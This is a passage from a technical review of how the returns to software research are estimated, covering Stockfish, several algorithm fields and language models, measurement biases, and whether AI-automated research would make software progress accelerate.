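The first term on the right is the familiar equation. In the second, dW is a random shock from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt, and η (eta) sets the typical size of the shocks. The exponents in the noise term are half as large because the shocks accumulate with the amount of research done rather than with calendar time. If a lab does four months' worth of research in one month, its expected progress that month is four times as large, but the typical size of the random part only doubles because good and bad luck partly cancel.

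Over a short interval Δ, the proportional rise in A is roughly normal, with mean m = θ A^(−β) R^λ Δ and variance v = η² A^(−β) R^λ Δ. For any values of the four parameters θ, β, λ and η, the model therefore gives a probability density for the rise x that actually occurred:

(1/√(2πv)) × exp(−(x − m)²/(2v))

Suppose efficiency rose by 12 per cent and the shocks have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The density of the observed rise is then 1.5 times as high under parameters that predict a 10 per cent rise as under parameters that predict 30 per cent. In this model the next rise depends only on the current level of A and on effort, so multiplying the densities for all the intervals gives the likelihood of the whole record.

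The normal approximation fails over an interval of ten years because A changes too much in that time. Erdil and colleagues therefore work with A^β instead of A. A^β follows a well-studied random process, for which David Roodman published an exact formula in 2020. With that formula they can calculate a likelihood even when they know A only at the start and end of a decade.

### The Stockfish chess engine

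Stockfish has by far the best data of any software they studied. The project estimates how many points each new version gains in Elo, the rating scale for chess strength. A chess engine also gains Elo when it gets more computing time, so Erdil and colleagues could convert each gain into an equivalent speed-up:

efficiency gain = exp(Elo gain / 142.987)

On this scale, 99 Elo points count as a doubling of software efficiency. This conversion gave the 255 values of A. The measure of effort is the number of tests per day, averaged over the previous 30 days.

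The standard errors are 18 per cent of the estimate for r (0.825), 20 per cent for λ (0.392) and 14 per cent for β (0.476). So the ratio r is estimated no more precisely here than the exponents, unlike in the US productivity data.

If the errors are roughly normal, the 90 per cent range for r is 0.58 to 1.07. The estimate is only 1.2 standard errors below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the estimate weak evidence against an accelerating feedback loop, provided that AI research resembles work on chess engines.

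Erdil and colleagues also checked whether effort helps to predict progress. They fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the record, once with λ free and once with λ set to zero, and compared how well each version predicted the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable under the version with λ free as under the version with λ set to zero. This is decent support for a positive λ, but they warn that extra controls or a different specification could overturn the result.

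The standard error also leaves out uncertainty about the Elo conversion. If a doubling in speed were actually worth 80 Elo points instead of 99, every measured gain in log A would be 24 per cent larger, β would be proportionally smaller, and r would rise above 1, to 1.02. The conversion isn't arbitrary, because it rests on a relationship between speed and Elo that the Stockfish project itself reports.

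### The jump of 2020 and the choice of noise

If shocks are normally distributed, a jump like the one in 2020, when Stockfish gained a neural network, is practically impossible. Erdil and colleagues warn that assuming normal shocks when the data contain jumps can bias the estimated exponents. For Stockfish they used stable distributions, a wider family in which extreme moves are less rare. A stability parameter controls how rare these moves are. At 2 the distribution is normal, while at 1.5 a move ten times as large is only about 32 times less common. They also required the large jumps to be upward.

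Even so, jumps as large as the one in 2020 were uncommon in simulations of the fitted model. The jump also influenced the prediction test, because the researchers chose the 80 per cent cut-off so that the model could learn from it. With an earlier cut-off, both versions of the model would have estimated the noise as nearly normal, and the winner would have been the one that assigned a slightly higher probability to the jump caused by the neural network.

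A jump can also help with estimation because it raises A while effort stays the same, so the change in the pace of progress afterwards is evidence about β alone. With β at 0.476, a jump that doubled efficiency should slow later growth by 28 per cent. But this works only if the neural network used up easy improvements as ordinary changes do. If it also made new ones available, growth would have slowed less after the jump, and the fitted β would be too low and r too high.

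Erdil and colleagues also consider two ways to model luck. In the first, each unit of research has its own luck. In the second, all research done at the same moment shares the same luck. If R^λ quadruples, expected progress quadruples in both models, but the random part of progress doubles in the first and quadruples in the second.

Whether luck is independent or shared affects the estimate because it changes how much weight each period gets. For example, a project might have two months of data and no rise in difficulty. In the first month, R^λ is 1 and efficiency rises by 1 per cent. In the second, R^λ is 4 and efficiency rises by 2 per cent. If luck is independent, the second month is more reliable, and the best estimate of θ is total progress divided by total research, which is 3/5, or 0.6 per cent. If luck is shared, both months are equally reliable, and the best estimate is the average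 of their separate ratios, 1 and 0.5 per cent, which is 0.75 per cent, a quarter higher.

The Stockfish fit uses another version of the noise model, in which the noise also depends on the current level of A. Erdil and colleagues say that choosing between independent and shared luck substantially changes estimates of λ, β and r in practice, but they published Stockfish results for only one noise model. The standard error of 0.15 was calculated assuming that this model is right, so the real uncertainty is larger by an unknown amount.

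### Learning from a single growth rate

Most fields of software have nothing like this record. Typically somebody has compared programs from ten or twenty years apart and published an average rate of improvement. Many combinations of the four parameters fit that one average perfectly, so maximum likelihood has no unique answer.

Bayesian inference is still possible. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that describes what someone believes before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the posterior, which describes what that person should believe after seeing the data. If two combinations of parameters fit the data equally well, their relative probability is the same in the posterior as in the prior.

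A simplified case shows how informative one growth rate can be. Someone believes that λ and β are independent and log-normally distributed, each with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.1 and 10. They then measure the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth in a field on a balanced growth path. The measured ratio is 1.5, with a 90 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of the true value.

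| Quantity | Median before (90% interval) | Median after (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate returns, λ | 1.0 (0.10 to 10) | 1.2 (0.24 to 6.3) |
| Rising difficulty, β | 1.0 (0.10 to 10) | 0.8 (0.16 to 4.2) |
| Total return, r | 1.0 (0.04 to 26) | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.2) |

The interval for r has narrowed from a factor of nearly 700 to a factor of about 2, but each exponent's interval still spans a factor of 27. Measuring the ratio better would hardly help, since even a perfect measurement would leave each exponent with a 26-fold interval. The growth rate is evidence about the difference between log λ and log β, but not about their sum. The exponents' intervals narrow only because very high or very low values of one exponent now require equally extreme values of the other.

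### The prior behind the narrowing

That example took balanced growth for granted. Without it, a single growth rate would say nothing about r. Leave out the noise, let effort grow at the steady rate g_R, and set both A and R to 1 at the start. Solving the equation for the end of the period then gives

A^β − 1 = k (R^λ − 1), where k = θ/(r g_R)

The number k is the field's initial growth rate divided by the rate it would have on a balanced path. If k is 1, the formula reduces to A = R^r, and r is exactly the ratio of growth rates. If k could take any value, every pair of positive λ and β would fit, each with its own k.

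So what can be learned about r depends on the prior for k. Erdil and colleagues gave λ, β, k and the size of the noise each a half-Cauchy prior, with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.08 to 12.7. (They adjusted the prior for k when β was below 1, to keep A positive.) They chose the half-Cauchy, which has a very long upper tail, to avoid imposing strong opinions. But centring k near 1 is a substantial assumption, because it makes balanced growth the typical case. They justified it by pointing out that effort and efficiency have grown exponentially together in many fields, and they acknowledged that the choice is significant. When efficiency grows more slowly than the prior implies, the estimate of r falls to account for part of the shortfall.

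The prior for k matters less when efficiency has grown a lot. Computer vision, the first field in the next table, became about 10,000 times as efficient in ten years. With β at 1, raising k from 0.5 to 2 lowers the r that fits its record only from 1.56 to 1.34. Linear programming became nine times as efficient in twenty years, and the same change in k lowers r from 1.95 to 1.11.

### Four fields with one observation each

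Erdil and colleagues applied this method to computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of linear constraints. They measured effort in each field by the number of different authors who published on it, using data from OpenAlex, a database of academic papers.

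| Field and period | Efficiency doubled every | Median β (90% interval) | Median λ (90% interval) | Median r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, before any data | n/a | 1.00 (0.08 to 12.7) | 1.00 (0.08 to 12.7) | 1.00 (0.03 to 37.5) |
| Computer vision, 2012 to 2022 | 9 months | 0.99 (0.22 to 4.05) | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02) | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015 to 2019 | 11 months | 1.02 (0.21 to 3.91) | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.65) | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
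| SAT solvers, 1997 to 2018 | 2 years | 0.65 (0.14 to 2.89) | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.3) | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998 to 2018 | 6.3 years | 1.29 (0.25 to 4.95) | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.77) | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

All four medians for r are above 1, but the strength of the evidence that r exceeds 1 varies. The posterior probability is more than 95 per cent for SAT solvers, between 75 and 95 per cent for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and only a little over half for linear programming. The intervals are narrowest, in relative terms, where efficiency grew most. The top of the interval is 3 times the bottom for computer vision and 13 times the bottom for linear programming.

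The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, also rests on one of the weakest measurements. Erdil and colleagues did not measure directly how fast solvers improved. They inferred that efficiency doubled every two years from a study which concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and from the classic rule that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. If solver efficiency had instead doubled every four years, the ratio of growth rates would fall from 4.17 to about 2.1.

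The separate exponents in the table should carry very little weight. Every median for λ is above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. That is hard to believe, because researchers duplicate so much of each other's work. This casts less doubt on the estimates of r, since a high λ comes with a high β along the ridge. But restricting λ to below 1 would make r less certain, because fields with small immediate returns take longer to settle onto a balanced path.

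A single observation from a field is not enough to test how well the model fits that field. If the equation were wrong for SAT solvers, the calculation would still produce an interval that looked just as reasonable. For this reason, Epoch AI gives more weight to Stockfish than to the four fields, but it still considers it very plausible that the returns to software research are above 1.

### Estimates for language models

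Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the three central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Ho and Whitfill's highest estimate was for language models, so the language model estimate must be 1.9.

Chan and colleagues give three 90 per cent intervals, 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, without saying which field each belongs to. The third must be for language models, because Ho and Whitfill describe the language-model interval as lying above 1 and only the third does. The first two are probably for computer vision and reinforcement learning respectively, because Ho and Whitfill discuss the fields in that order and the intervals resemble the earlier ones for those fields.

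Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of published papers, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of unique authors. For language models, Ho and Whitfill counted papers that OpenAlex classes under both natural language processing and deep learning. This count omits work in neighbouring fields that language models depend on. For example, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, uses "residual connections", an idea that draws heavily on computer vision research.

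They therefore tried a second measure, based on staff and compute at OpenAI since late 2022. Here they used the ratio of growth rates, with these yearly logarithmic rates:

- 1.1 for the efficiency of training, or threefold a year
- 1.3 for OpenAI's spending on compute
- 0.85 for its staff

They weighted compute at 0.67, the average of two estimates of its share of OpenAI's research spending. The first, 59 per cent, is based on a 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. The second, about 75 per cent, counts only research staff and includes pay in shares and a broader set of research costs. With a weight of 0.67, effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. Using 59 or 75 per cent instead gives 0.99 or 0.93.

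That narrow range reflects only uncertainty about the compute share. The rate of 1.3 measures growth in spending, and a dollar buys more compute each year. If the price of compute fell by 30 per cent a year, the quantity of compute grew at about 1.66, and r drops to 0.79. But Ho and Whitfill suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, sped up software progress. If so, a ratio that assumes steady growth would be too low.

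The two measures therefore put r for language models at 1.9 and at just under 1. Most of the gap comes from their different estimates of how fast effort grew. With efficiency growing threefold a year, an r of 1.9 implies that effort grew about 1.8-fold a year, whereas OpenAI's inputs grew about 3.2-fold. The count of papers probably misses much of the growth in effort at the labs, because they don't publish everything and the count doesn't include their compute. OpenAI's inputs leave out the slower-growing academic work that the company draws on. The true r could reasonably lie between the two estimates, but there is no good way to say where.

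Calculations from 2026 haven't settled this. Chan and colleagues still rely on the paper-based estimates, averaging the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Tadepalli gets 1.07, and Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for calibration. Both values are ratios of growth rates and are closer to the figure from OpenAI's inputs.

### Comparing the estimates

The first six rows below come from Erdil and colleagues and the last four from Ho and Whitfill. The intervals for the US economy and Stockfish extend 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, and the other intervals are Bayesian.

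| Domain | Output measure | Input measure | Observations | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Total factor productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 67 | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Stockfish | Elo gains converted into speed | Tests per day | 255 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision | Training efficiency | Authors | 1 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Efficiency in use of training samples | Authors | 1 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
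| SAT solvers | Algorithmic speed | Authors | 1 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Algorithmic speed | Authors | 1 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Average rate of software progress | Papers | 1 | 1.2 to 1.9 | Probably 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Average rate of software progress | Papers | 1 | 1.2 to 1.9 | Probably 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | Average rate of software progress | Papers | 1 | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
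| Language models | Training efficiency | OpenAI's staff and compute spending | 1 | 0.96 | None given |

Much of the contrast in the table between the chess engine, which is below 1, and the AI fields above 1 comes from the method. The ratio of growth rates for Stockfish was 2.4, and the slowdown in its progress was visible only in the detailed record. In the four fields with one observation, the Bayesian medians stayed fairly close to the ratios. If Erdil and colleagues had known only Stockfish's average growth rate, they would probably have reported an r of around 2. Progress in the other fields may have been slowing in the same way, which an average growth rate can't show.

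The gap between SAT solvers and linear programming comes from the data. Both estimates use the same method and kind of input, and the ratios imply that the number of authors grew by similar amounts, about sixfold and fourfold. But efficiency grew about 1,400-fold for SAT solvers and ninefold for linear programming. The two results for language models also differ mainly because of the data, specifically the choice of input. Dividing growth rates instead of using the Bayesian method explains little of that gap, since the Bayesian medians were lower than the ratios in all four of the earlier fields.

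The figure for the US economy is low because productivity grew far more slowly than measured research effort. The method can't account for it, since the simple ratio of growth rates is almost as low. Every estimate for AI in the table uses a single average rate of progress, and more observations will only become available when someone publishes a series that tracks efficiency from year to year.

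## How errors in measuring progress and effort change the total return

The standard error of an estimate of r reflects only chance variation in the data, not whether the data measure the right thing. On a balanced growth path, r is g_A/g_R, so a g_A that is 20 per cent too high makes r 20 per cent too high, and a g_R that is 20 per cent too high makes r about 17 per cent too low. More observations with the same bias would narrow the interval around the estimate without removing the error.

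These percentages refer to logarithmic growth rates. Reporting sixfold yearly progress when the true figure is threefold doubles the yearly factor but overstates g_A, and therefore r, by 63 per cent.

### Published rates of software progress

The usual reference point, threefold progress a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits a statistical model to 103 Transformers and 127 language models of other designs. This estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. If effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, r is between 0.63 and 1.63 for that range.

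Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes half the time. If one per cent more training compute lengthens the horizon by e per cent, then

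g_A = g_H/e − g_T

where g_H is the growth rate of the horizon and g_T that of training compute. The result is about 3.5-fold a year. Software gets the credit for whatever growth compute doesn't explain, so this subtraction magnifies any error in e. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, lowering e by 20 per cent doubles the estimate to sevenfold, and raising it by 20 per cent cuts it to 2.2-fold. The corresponding values of r are 1.77 and 0.72. The estimate of e comes from only two families of models.

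Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) have the same difficulty in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale of capability. To estimate compute's contribution, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family uses one training recipe, which holds software roughly constant. The average of the three gives sixfold progress a year. LLaMA 2 alone gives fourfold and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives twentyfold, which would put r at 1.26 and 2.73 respectively. They distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

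In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all of training. He thinks earlier estimates miss much of the gain from post-training, but calls the evidence shoddy. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. That analysis draws a line through the most compute-efficient models from 2023 to 2025.

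In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which they replaced a modern language model's components with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. They estimate 2.1-fold progress a year for training runs that grow with the compute trend. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

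| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly software progress | r if effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale, as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues | Pre-training | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large scale | Pre-training | 2.1-fold (2.5-fold in the summary) | 0.68 (0.83) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training | 3-fold | 1.00 |
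| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | All training | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of frontier models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 1.63 (0 to 3.56) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | 2.10 (0.63 to 3.56) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold | 2.52 to 3.73 |

Assuming tenfold rather than 1.5-fold progress raises r by a factor of nearly six. Ho and Whitfill assumed threefold progress when they used OpenAI's inputs to estimate r at 0.96. With tenfold progress, their estimate would be 2.0.

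Part of the spread comes from differences in what the estimates cover. Labs also use their research staff and experiments for post-training, so dividing pre-training progress alone by the growth of all effort makes r too low. Catch-up rates probably make r too high, because a model that catches up can learn from the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), and its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Progress also looks faster than it is if developers tune their models to the benchmarks.

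The model behind the threefold figure assumes that every lab has equally good software at any given date. Ho concedes that this is false, and reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. At that extreme, r would be about 0.1. If the data include small models mainly when their software is unusually good, the model underestimates the contribution of compute and overestimates that of software. If the labs with the most compute also have the best software, the bias is reversed.

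The estimates also cover different years. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. Their figures imply that growth in compute accounted for about 0.25 units of the average yearly rise. If it accounted for that much in both periods, software progress rose from 1.8-fold to 13-fold a year. If effort tripled every year throughout, r would have risen from 0.54 to 2.4. The acceleration may not be real, since their method also found one in 38 per cent of simulations that contained none. But it shows how large an error could result from dividing software progress in one period by effort growth in another.

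Tenfold progress a year would compound to a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released at the end of 2024. Ho doubts that changes in model design explain so large a gain, given how similar the two models are. He thinks most of it comes from better data, and some from inventions that become more useful as compute grows.

### Progress that depends on compute

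The definition of A works best if a better algorithm cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the inventions they tested do this, but the most important one, the Transformer, does not. They compared it with the LSTM, the design it replaced, by training small models of both kinds at a range of sizes. Prediction error above its unavoidable minimum was proportional to compute to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM.

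With these exponents, each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, the advantage grows about 1.5-fold a year even without new inventions. If effort tripled in a year, someone measuring progress against the LSTM would report an r of about 0.36, even though all of that progress came from added compute, while someone using the Transformer as the baseline would report zero.

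Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains they reconstructed, measured in logs, to the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about 20 per cent of total gains to the Transformer. For a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues think total progress over a decade might be no more than 20-fold. A 20-fold gain over a decade is 1.35-fold a year, which gives an r of 0.27.

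These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 10^22, the 2023 level on their trend for notable models. When they varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, keeping the measured result at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. Over the eleven years they cover, that is 1.8- to 2.6-fold a year, which would put r between 0.51 and 0.87. They also didn't test improvements in data or post-training, so the true rate of software progress could well be higher.

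An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows what scale dependence could do to a forecast. The usual method assumes that capability, C, equals A × T, where T is training compute, and calculates A as C/T. They contrast this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here an algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to use it. Suppose A is 100 and T is 1, so C is 1. If the lab then raises its compute a hundredfold, C rises to 10,000. The usual method divides this by T, now 100, which gives an apparent hundredfold improvement in software even though the lab's algorithms haven't changed. If the lab instead automates its research and keeps T at 1, even a thousandfold improvement in A leaves C at 1. An r estimated while compute was growing would then be badly misleading about research on a fixed stock of chips.

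Cunningham and colleagues also reply that labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because the labs expected their compute to grow. Labs had little reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, and they couldn't have tested algorithms that needed more compute than anyone had. If compute stopped growing, researchers could change direction, as academics with small budgets already do to some extent.

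Some evidence supports this reply. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which is small by current standards, has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. If effort tripled each year, r would be 0.85, far above the 0.27 for tiny runs. So progress at a fixed and modest level of performance can be quick when people work on it. However, training time can also fall because code uses the chips better, which doesn't reduce the number of operations. Scale dependence makes the historical r too high for a forecast with fixed compute, but nobody knows how much of this bias would remain once researchers changed their aims.

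### Training efficiency and running efficiency

Nearly all of these estimates measure the compute needed to *train* a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to *run* one. Chan and colleagues expect that even the current pace of efficiency improvements would make such a workforce 100 times larger over months or years. This would take 4.2 years if running efficiency triples every year, and two years if it grows tenfold every year.

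Some inventions make models more efficient to train or to run, but not both. Multi-query attention makes models cheaper to run by reducing the memory they need while producing text, but Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates its gain in training efficiency at 1x, or no improvement. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but these models use much more compute for each answer. Counting that shift as a tenfold rise in A would overstate the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run.

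Prices provide some evidence about running efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post revised in February 2026, quotes a study that started from the falling price of a given level of performance. The study covered only open models, to limit the effect of competition. After removing the fall in hardware prices, it found an improvement of about threefold a year, the same as the reference figure for pre-training. This mildly supports using training efficiency as a stand-in for running efficiency. Raw prices are unsuitable because they also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower margins. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Mistaking that for software progress would give an r of 2.3.

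If log running efficiency grows half as fast as log training efficiency, a fourfold gain in training efficiency only doubles the number of AI researchers, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. But better training also produces more capable researchers, which lowers that threshold. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, one per cent more training efficiency raises capability by 6.5 per cent on their chosen scale, and one per cent more capability is equivalent to 0.15 to 0.3 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying these figures shows that one per cent more training efficiency is equivalent to about one to two per cent more researchers.

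If AI labour were the only input to research, the threshold for r would therefore be between 0.5 and 1, even with no gain in running efficiency. This calculation is rough because the figures for the value of capability combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

Cunningham and colleagues also model training efficiency and running efficiency as two separate kinds of progress, each of which helps research on the other. This extra feedback loop can make progress accelerate even when training efficiency alone would not. They doubt that the loop is currently strong. In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, and the returns to more spending fell much faster than they do for human labour.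 If the same is true of other research tasks, making AI cheaper to run would add a lot of AI labour but little research progress.

### Measuring effort

Overestimating how fast effort grows makes the estimate of r too low. In the following examples, staff, compute and software efficiency all triple every year and staff accounts for a third of research costs, so the correct r is 1 unless stated otherwise.

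Companies are more likely to disclose their total staff than their number of researchers. If a lab's total staff triples because it is hiring salespeople, while its research staff only doubles, effort grows 2.6-fold and the correct r is 1.14. Using total staff would make r too low. It would make r too high if the lab moved existing staff into research.

Counting only the leading labs usually gives a lower r than counting the whole field, but the estimate can still be too high because it leaves out outsiders whose ideas the labs borrow. Bloom and colleagues had trouble deciding whom to count when they considered studying the falling price of light. They left the case out because, as they explain in a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they didn't know how to construct a series covering all the relevant research.

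Erdil and colleagues would ideally use the data on progress to choose the input measure, but they find that often no available measure does significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. The choice between a narrow and a broad count then depends on judgement about who contributes.

Changes in researcher quality matter less, at least at the rates that seem likely. If average quality falls by 10 per cent a year as a lab hires more widely, true effort grows slightly less than threefold and the correct r is 1.03, so a plain headcount makes r too low. But if coding assistants make each researcher 1.5 times as productive over a year, and the effort index doesn't already count those tools under K, the correct r is 0.89 and the headcount makes it too high.

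The index may also leave out data. If Ho is right that most software progress comes from better data, then the output side of the ratio includes gains from purchased data. He reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data, including the environments in which models practise tasks. Omitting these purchases from the index makes r too high if they grow faster than other inputs. If data purchases made up a tenth of costs and grew fivefold a year, including them would lower r from 1 to 0.96. A larger share would lower r further, but Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what labs spend.

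Measuring effort by spending avoids counting people but requires a price index, and the choice of index matters more when pay rises quickly. Suppose that, in the same lab, pay doubles in a year while the price of compute falls by 30 per cent:

| Adjustment to spending | Apparent growth of effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and compute prices, weighted by cost | 3.0-fold | 1.00 |
| None | 3.0-fold | 1.01 |
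| Wages only | 1.5-fold | 2.76 |
| Compute prices only | 4.3-fold | 0.76 |

Unadjusted spending gives almost the right r here, but only because falling compute prices and rising wages happen to offset each other. If wages were stable, r would be too high, because spending would understate the growth in effort as compute prices fell. If compute prices were stable and wages rose, r would be too low. Dividing spending by wages alone makes r far too high, and dividing it by compute prices alone makes r too low.

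Even with the right weights, how much of a rise in pay the index should remove depends on why pay rose. If labs are bidding against each other for the same people, the index should remove the whole rise. If higher pay attracts better researchers, part of the rise is a real increase in effort, and removing that part makes the estimate of r too high. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish their own price index alongside their total research spending.

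## Which forecasts the total return can support

A forecaster who knew r exactly could make some forecasts directly from it. On a balanced growth path, software efficiency grows r times as fast as effort, so r gives the long-run effect of a slowdown in hiring and chip purchases. If r is 1, and staff and compute both went from tripling each year to growing 1.5-fold, yearly growth in software efficiency would eventually fall from threefold to 1.5-fold too. The forecaster doesn't need to separate the effects of labour and compute, because both slow down together.

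Even in this easy case, r doesn't determine the timing. Half of the fall would take about a year and a half if λ is 0.5, and almost eight years if λ is 0.1.

Forecasting automated research also requires estimating whether progress would accelerate once AI does all the research and, if so, how quickly the acceleration would build.

### Whether progress accelerates

A positive feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. Better computer chips power better chip-design tools, as Chan and colleagues point out, yet the chip industry has needed ever more researchers to keep up a steady pace. An essay by Forethought, where Tom Davidson works, likewise treats AI improving AI as one feedback loop among many and examines when such loops lead to accelerating growth.

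On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A. The number of chips available for experiments stays constant, but better software may let each chip support more experiments. Suppose that one per cent more software efficiency adds h per cent to the experiments a lab can run. The effort term L^a E^b then grows as A^(a+hb), and progress accelerates if

(a + hb)/β > 1

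If h is 1, better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as much as it reduces the compute needed for AI labour. Every input then scales with A, and the condition depends only on r, which must exceed 1. If h is 0, the condition is a/β > 1, where a/β is r multiplied by labour's share of the exponent, a/λ. If r is 1.5 and labour's share is two thirds, a/β is exactly 1, so progress would stay exponential.

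| Labour's share of the exponent | r needed if experiments get no cheaper (h = 0) | r needed if h = 0.5 | r needed if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| One half | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| Two thirds | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The central estimates of r for language models run from just under 1 to 1.9. If labour's share is one third and experiments continue to need as much compute as they do now, even 1.9 is well below the required value.

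Forecasts can easily double-count the compute that better software saves on experiments. Suppose that in the past staff and chips each grew at a logarithmic rate of 1 a year, software efficiency grew at 1.5, and labour's share is two thirds. The usual ratio gives an r of 1.5. But if better software was already reducing the compute needed per experiment by the full efficiency gain, the supply of experiments grew at 2.5 rather than 1, effort grew at (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(2.5) = 1.5, and the true r is 1. A forecaster can either multiply the r of 1.5 by labour's share or use the corrected r of 1 on its own, and both give exactly 1. Combining the uncorrected 1.5 with the assumption that experiments scale with software efficiency would wrongly predict an acceleration.

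The uncorrected figure is the right one to use alone only if the fall in compute per experiment is new. It could be new if labs have so far used all the compute they saved to run larger experiments, and would stop doing so once their chip supply stopped growing.

A related problem affects estimates that measure effort by counting papers or authors. Chan and colleagues define r as the return to labour alone, because they want to know what happens when compute stays roughly constant. But the estimates they use come from years in which compute grew quickly, so counting only authors attributes to labour some progress that extra compute made possible. If staff, compute and software efficiency all double every year and labour's share is one half, dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff gives 1, while the return to labour alone is 0.5. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this confounding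 makes r too high for a forecast with fixed compute.

### When labour's share falls

So far labour's share has been constant, which requires an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1. With σ below 1, the share falls as AI labour grows. Each extra researcher has fewer experiments to work with, so one per cent more labour adds less and less to effort.

Suppose that labour's share is two thirds when automation is complete, that experiments get no cheaper, and that AI labour has since grown by a factor of L. The effort function with constant σ then gives

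labour's share = 2 / (2 + L^((1−σ)/σ))

If r is 1.8 and labour's share starts at 2/3, progress accelerates at first, because 1.8 × 2/3 is 1.2, which is greater than 1. It stops accelerating when labour's share drops below 1/1.8, or about 56 per cent.

| σ | Labour's share after a tenfold rise in AI labour | Rise in AI labour before progress starts to slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 1.6-fold |
| 0.8 | 53% | 6.6-fold |
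| 0.9 | 61% | 69-fold |
| 0.95 | 64% | 7,600-fold |
| 1 | 67% | Never |

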